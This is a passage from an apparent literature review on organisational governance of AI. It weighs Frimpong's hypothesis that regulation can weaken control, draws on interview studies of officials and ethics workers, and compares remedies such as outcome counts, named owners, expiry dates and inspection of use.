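In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Victor Frimpong proposes that under growing regulation, additional committees and procedures can reduce an organisation's control over its AI. This goes further than Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling, in which a ceremonial committee leaves the work as it was. Frimpong separates governance formalisation, meaning the visible committees, policies and roles, from governance control, meaning the ability to change or stop a system.

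Frimpong gives the example of a bank's lending system. Technology staff run it, compliance staff interpret the rules, lawyers manage liability, another team looks after the data, and operational managers act on the results, but nobody has clear authority to stop the system. Advisory committees without a veto improve the bank's appearance, outside suppliers control the software, and extra layers of approval slow the response to an emergency. Frimpong expects the effect to be strongest where the AI is complex, the organisation depends on suppliers, and its overseers have little authority.

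The paper is conceptual and presents no data. Each of these difficulties is plausible, but the claim that regulation causes them is harder to support. A large bank with complicated AI would probably have both many committees and weak control even if the committees did no harm. It might also buy software from a supplier because that is cheaper, whatever the regulator demands. Frimpong also suggests treating multiple committees and overlapping reporting lines as a sign of scattered authority, but formalisation itself means having more committees. A researcher who used these indicators would find that formalisation is associated with scattered authority partly by definition.

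A fairer test would measure control directly. A researcher could time how long staff take to stop a system in a drill, before and after a new rule comes into force, and compare companies covered by the rule with similar companies that are not.

Schmitz and colleagues' interviews with six German officials give the hypothesis mixed support. Project teams and compliance teams often had adversarial relations, and some project teams cut back their plans before showing them to anyone. But the staff responsible for matters such as data protection had real power, including vetoes, and well-established oversight generally existed only where the law required it. In these agencies, regulation seems to have created control. Germany had no specific law on AI at the time, and only one official reported an AI-specific body with formal authority.

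Schmitz and colleagues argue that AI agents will make the present arrangement less workable, because agents act too often, and across too many departments, for separate units to approve each event. In their view, the departments that use agents must take on part of the oversight. Officials reported that projects went better when oversight staff sat on the project's steering team. The six officials had all taken a course that the first author coordinated, so they may know more about AI than most of their colleagues. The study is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does.

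### When hollow structures do some good

Symbolic offices can gain real influence. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at American technology companies. These workers had little authority over products and depended on personal relationships and support from senior managers, but they could still get changes made by presenting a concern as preparation for regulation or as a matter of product quality. Some also built their checks into the product release procedure, so they did not have to persuade each team from scratch.

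Ethics specialists had narrow influence. One might get a company to repair a hiring tool that misreads foreign qualifications, since that is a defect and could also break the law. It would be much harder to stop a tool that works as intended but that applicants find degrading. Ahlawat and colleagues think future regulation could help close this gap, which is nearly the opposite of Frimpong's prediction. The interviewees had a personal interest in believing their work mattered, but they mostly described frustration.

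*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), another review of Edelman's book, asks when symbolic structures might become effective. The government agency Tilcsik studied changed when new staff took its ceremonial budget procedure seriously. Gagua and colleagues describe a multidisciplinary ethics board for AuroraAI, a Finnish government project, that supported the use of anonymised data but had limited influence because it was created late. An ethics board that a government creates for appearance is more likely to have influence if it starts work before the main decisions are made.

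Idle systems also do little direct harm. A screening tool that nobody uses cannot refuse anyone a permit. The main problems are wasted money, a false entry on a list and perhaps an open connection to personal data. Punishing offices for every idle system could make matters worse, because a frightened manager might order clerks to run applications through a bad tool.

### Remedies and the conditions they change

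The main remedies work on different conditions, and an organisation can meet each of them in form.

| Remedy | Condition it changes | Problem it helps with | How to comply only in form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count outcomes | Reports show activity but not results | False counts and paper safeguards | Choose an outcome that was improving anyway |
| Name an owner | Nobody has to answer for the system | Faults that nobody reports or repairs | Name somebody without the time or power to act |
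| Set an expiry date | A system stays approved if nobody does anything | Dormant access | Renew every system automatically |
| Inspect use | Overseers see documents and not work | False counts and paper safeguards | Rehearse a demonstration for the inspector |

Counting outcomes has the best evidence behind it, though that evidence comes from employment law. Krieger and colleagues cite research finding that American employers appointed more women and minority managers when they had signed compliance agreements with goals and timetables, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. For the permits office, an outcome might be the number of days an applicant waits or the share of refusals overturned on appeal. Counting outcomes works less well where nobody can agree what a good result is, as with a policy paper. Lowering a quota, as the medical-device company did, reduces padding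 but gives overseers no information about results.

A named owner helps only if that person can stop the system. Frimpong recommends a clear owner, concentrated veto power and direct access to technical information, and this advice holds even if the inversion hypothesis is wrong. The owner of a purchased system also needs a contract that gives the organisation the right to inspect it, because otherwise the owner could be blamed for a fault they cannot investigate.

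With an expiry date, use of a system ends unless someone justifies continuing it. New York's hiring law similarly bars an employer from using a covered tool unless an auditor has examined it within the past year. An office could apply the same rule to data access, ending it after twelve months unless the system's owner showed who had used the system and for what. A hurried manager may renew everything, but a renewal form that requires the names of three recent users is harder to complete for a system that has none. Some systems would need a longer period, because a twelve-month limit could shut down a useful tool that people need only once every few years, such as one for handling flood claims.

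Inspecting use is the most expensive remedy and probably the hardest to fake. An inspector can sit with a clerk for a morning or, with the office's consent, put 20 applications with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Green would require this kind of evidence before adoption. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that its planned form of human oversight works, and the public could then review the plan and reject it through a democratic process. This would stop an office from claiming a safeguard that exists only on paper, but it would also delay useful systems, so it suits decisions about benefits or prison better than a tool that edits emails.

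Expiry dates also help inspectors reach more working systems. In the example of the ministry with 100 listed systems, inspectors would reach 20 working systems a year instead of eight if expiry dates removed the 60 idle ones. They would still miss the ten that nobody had listed.
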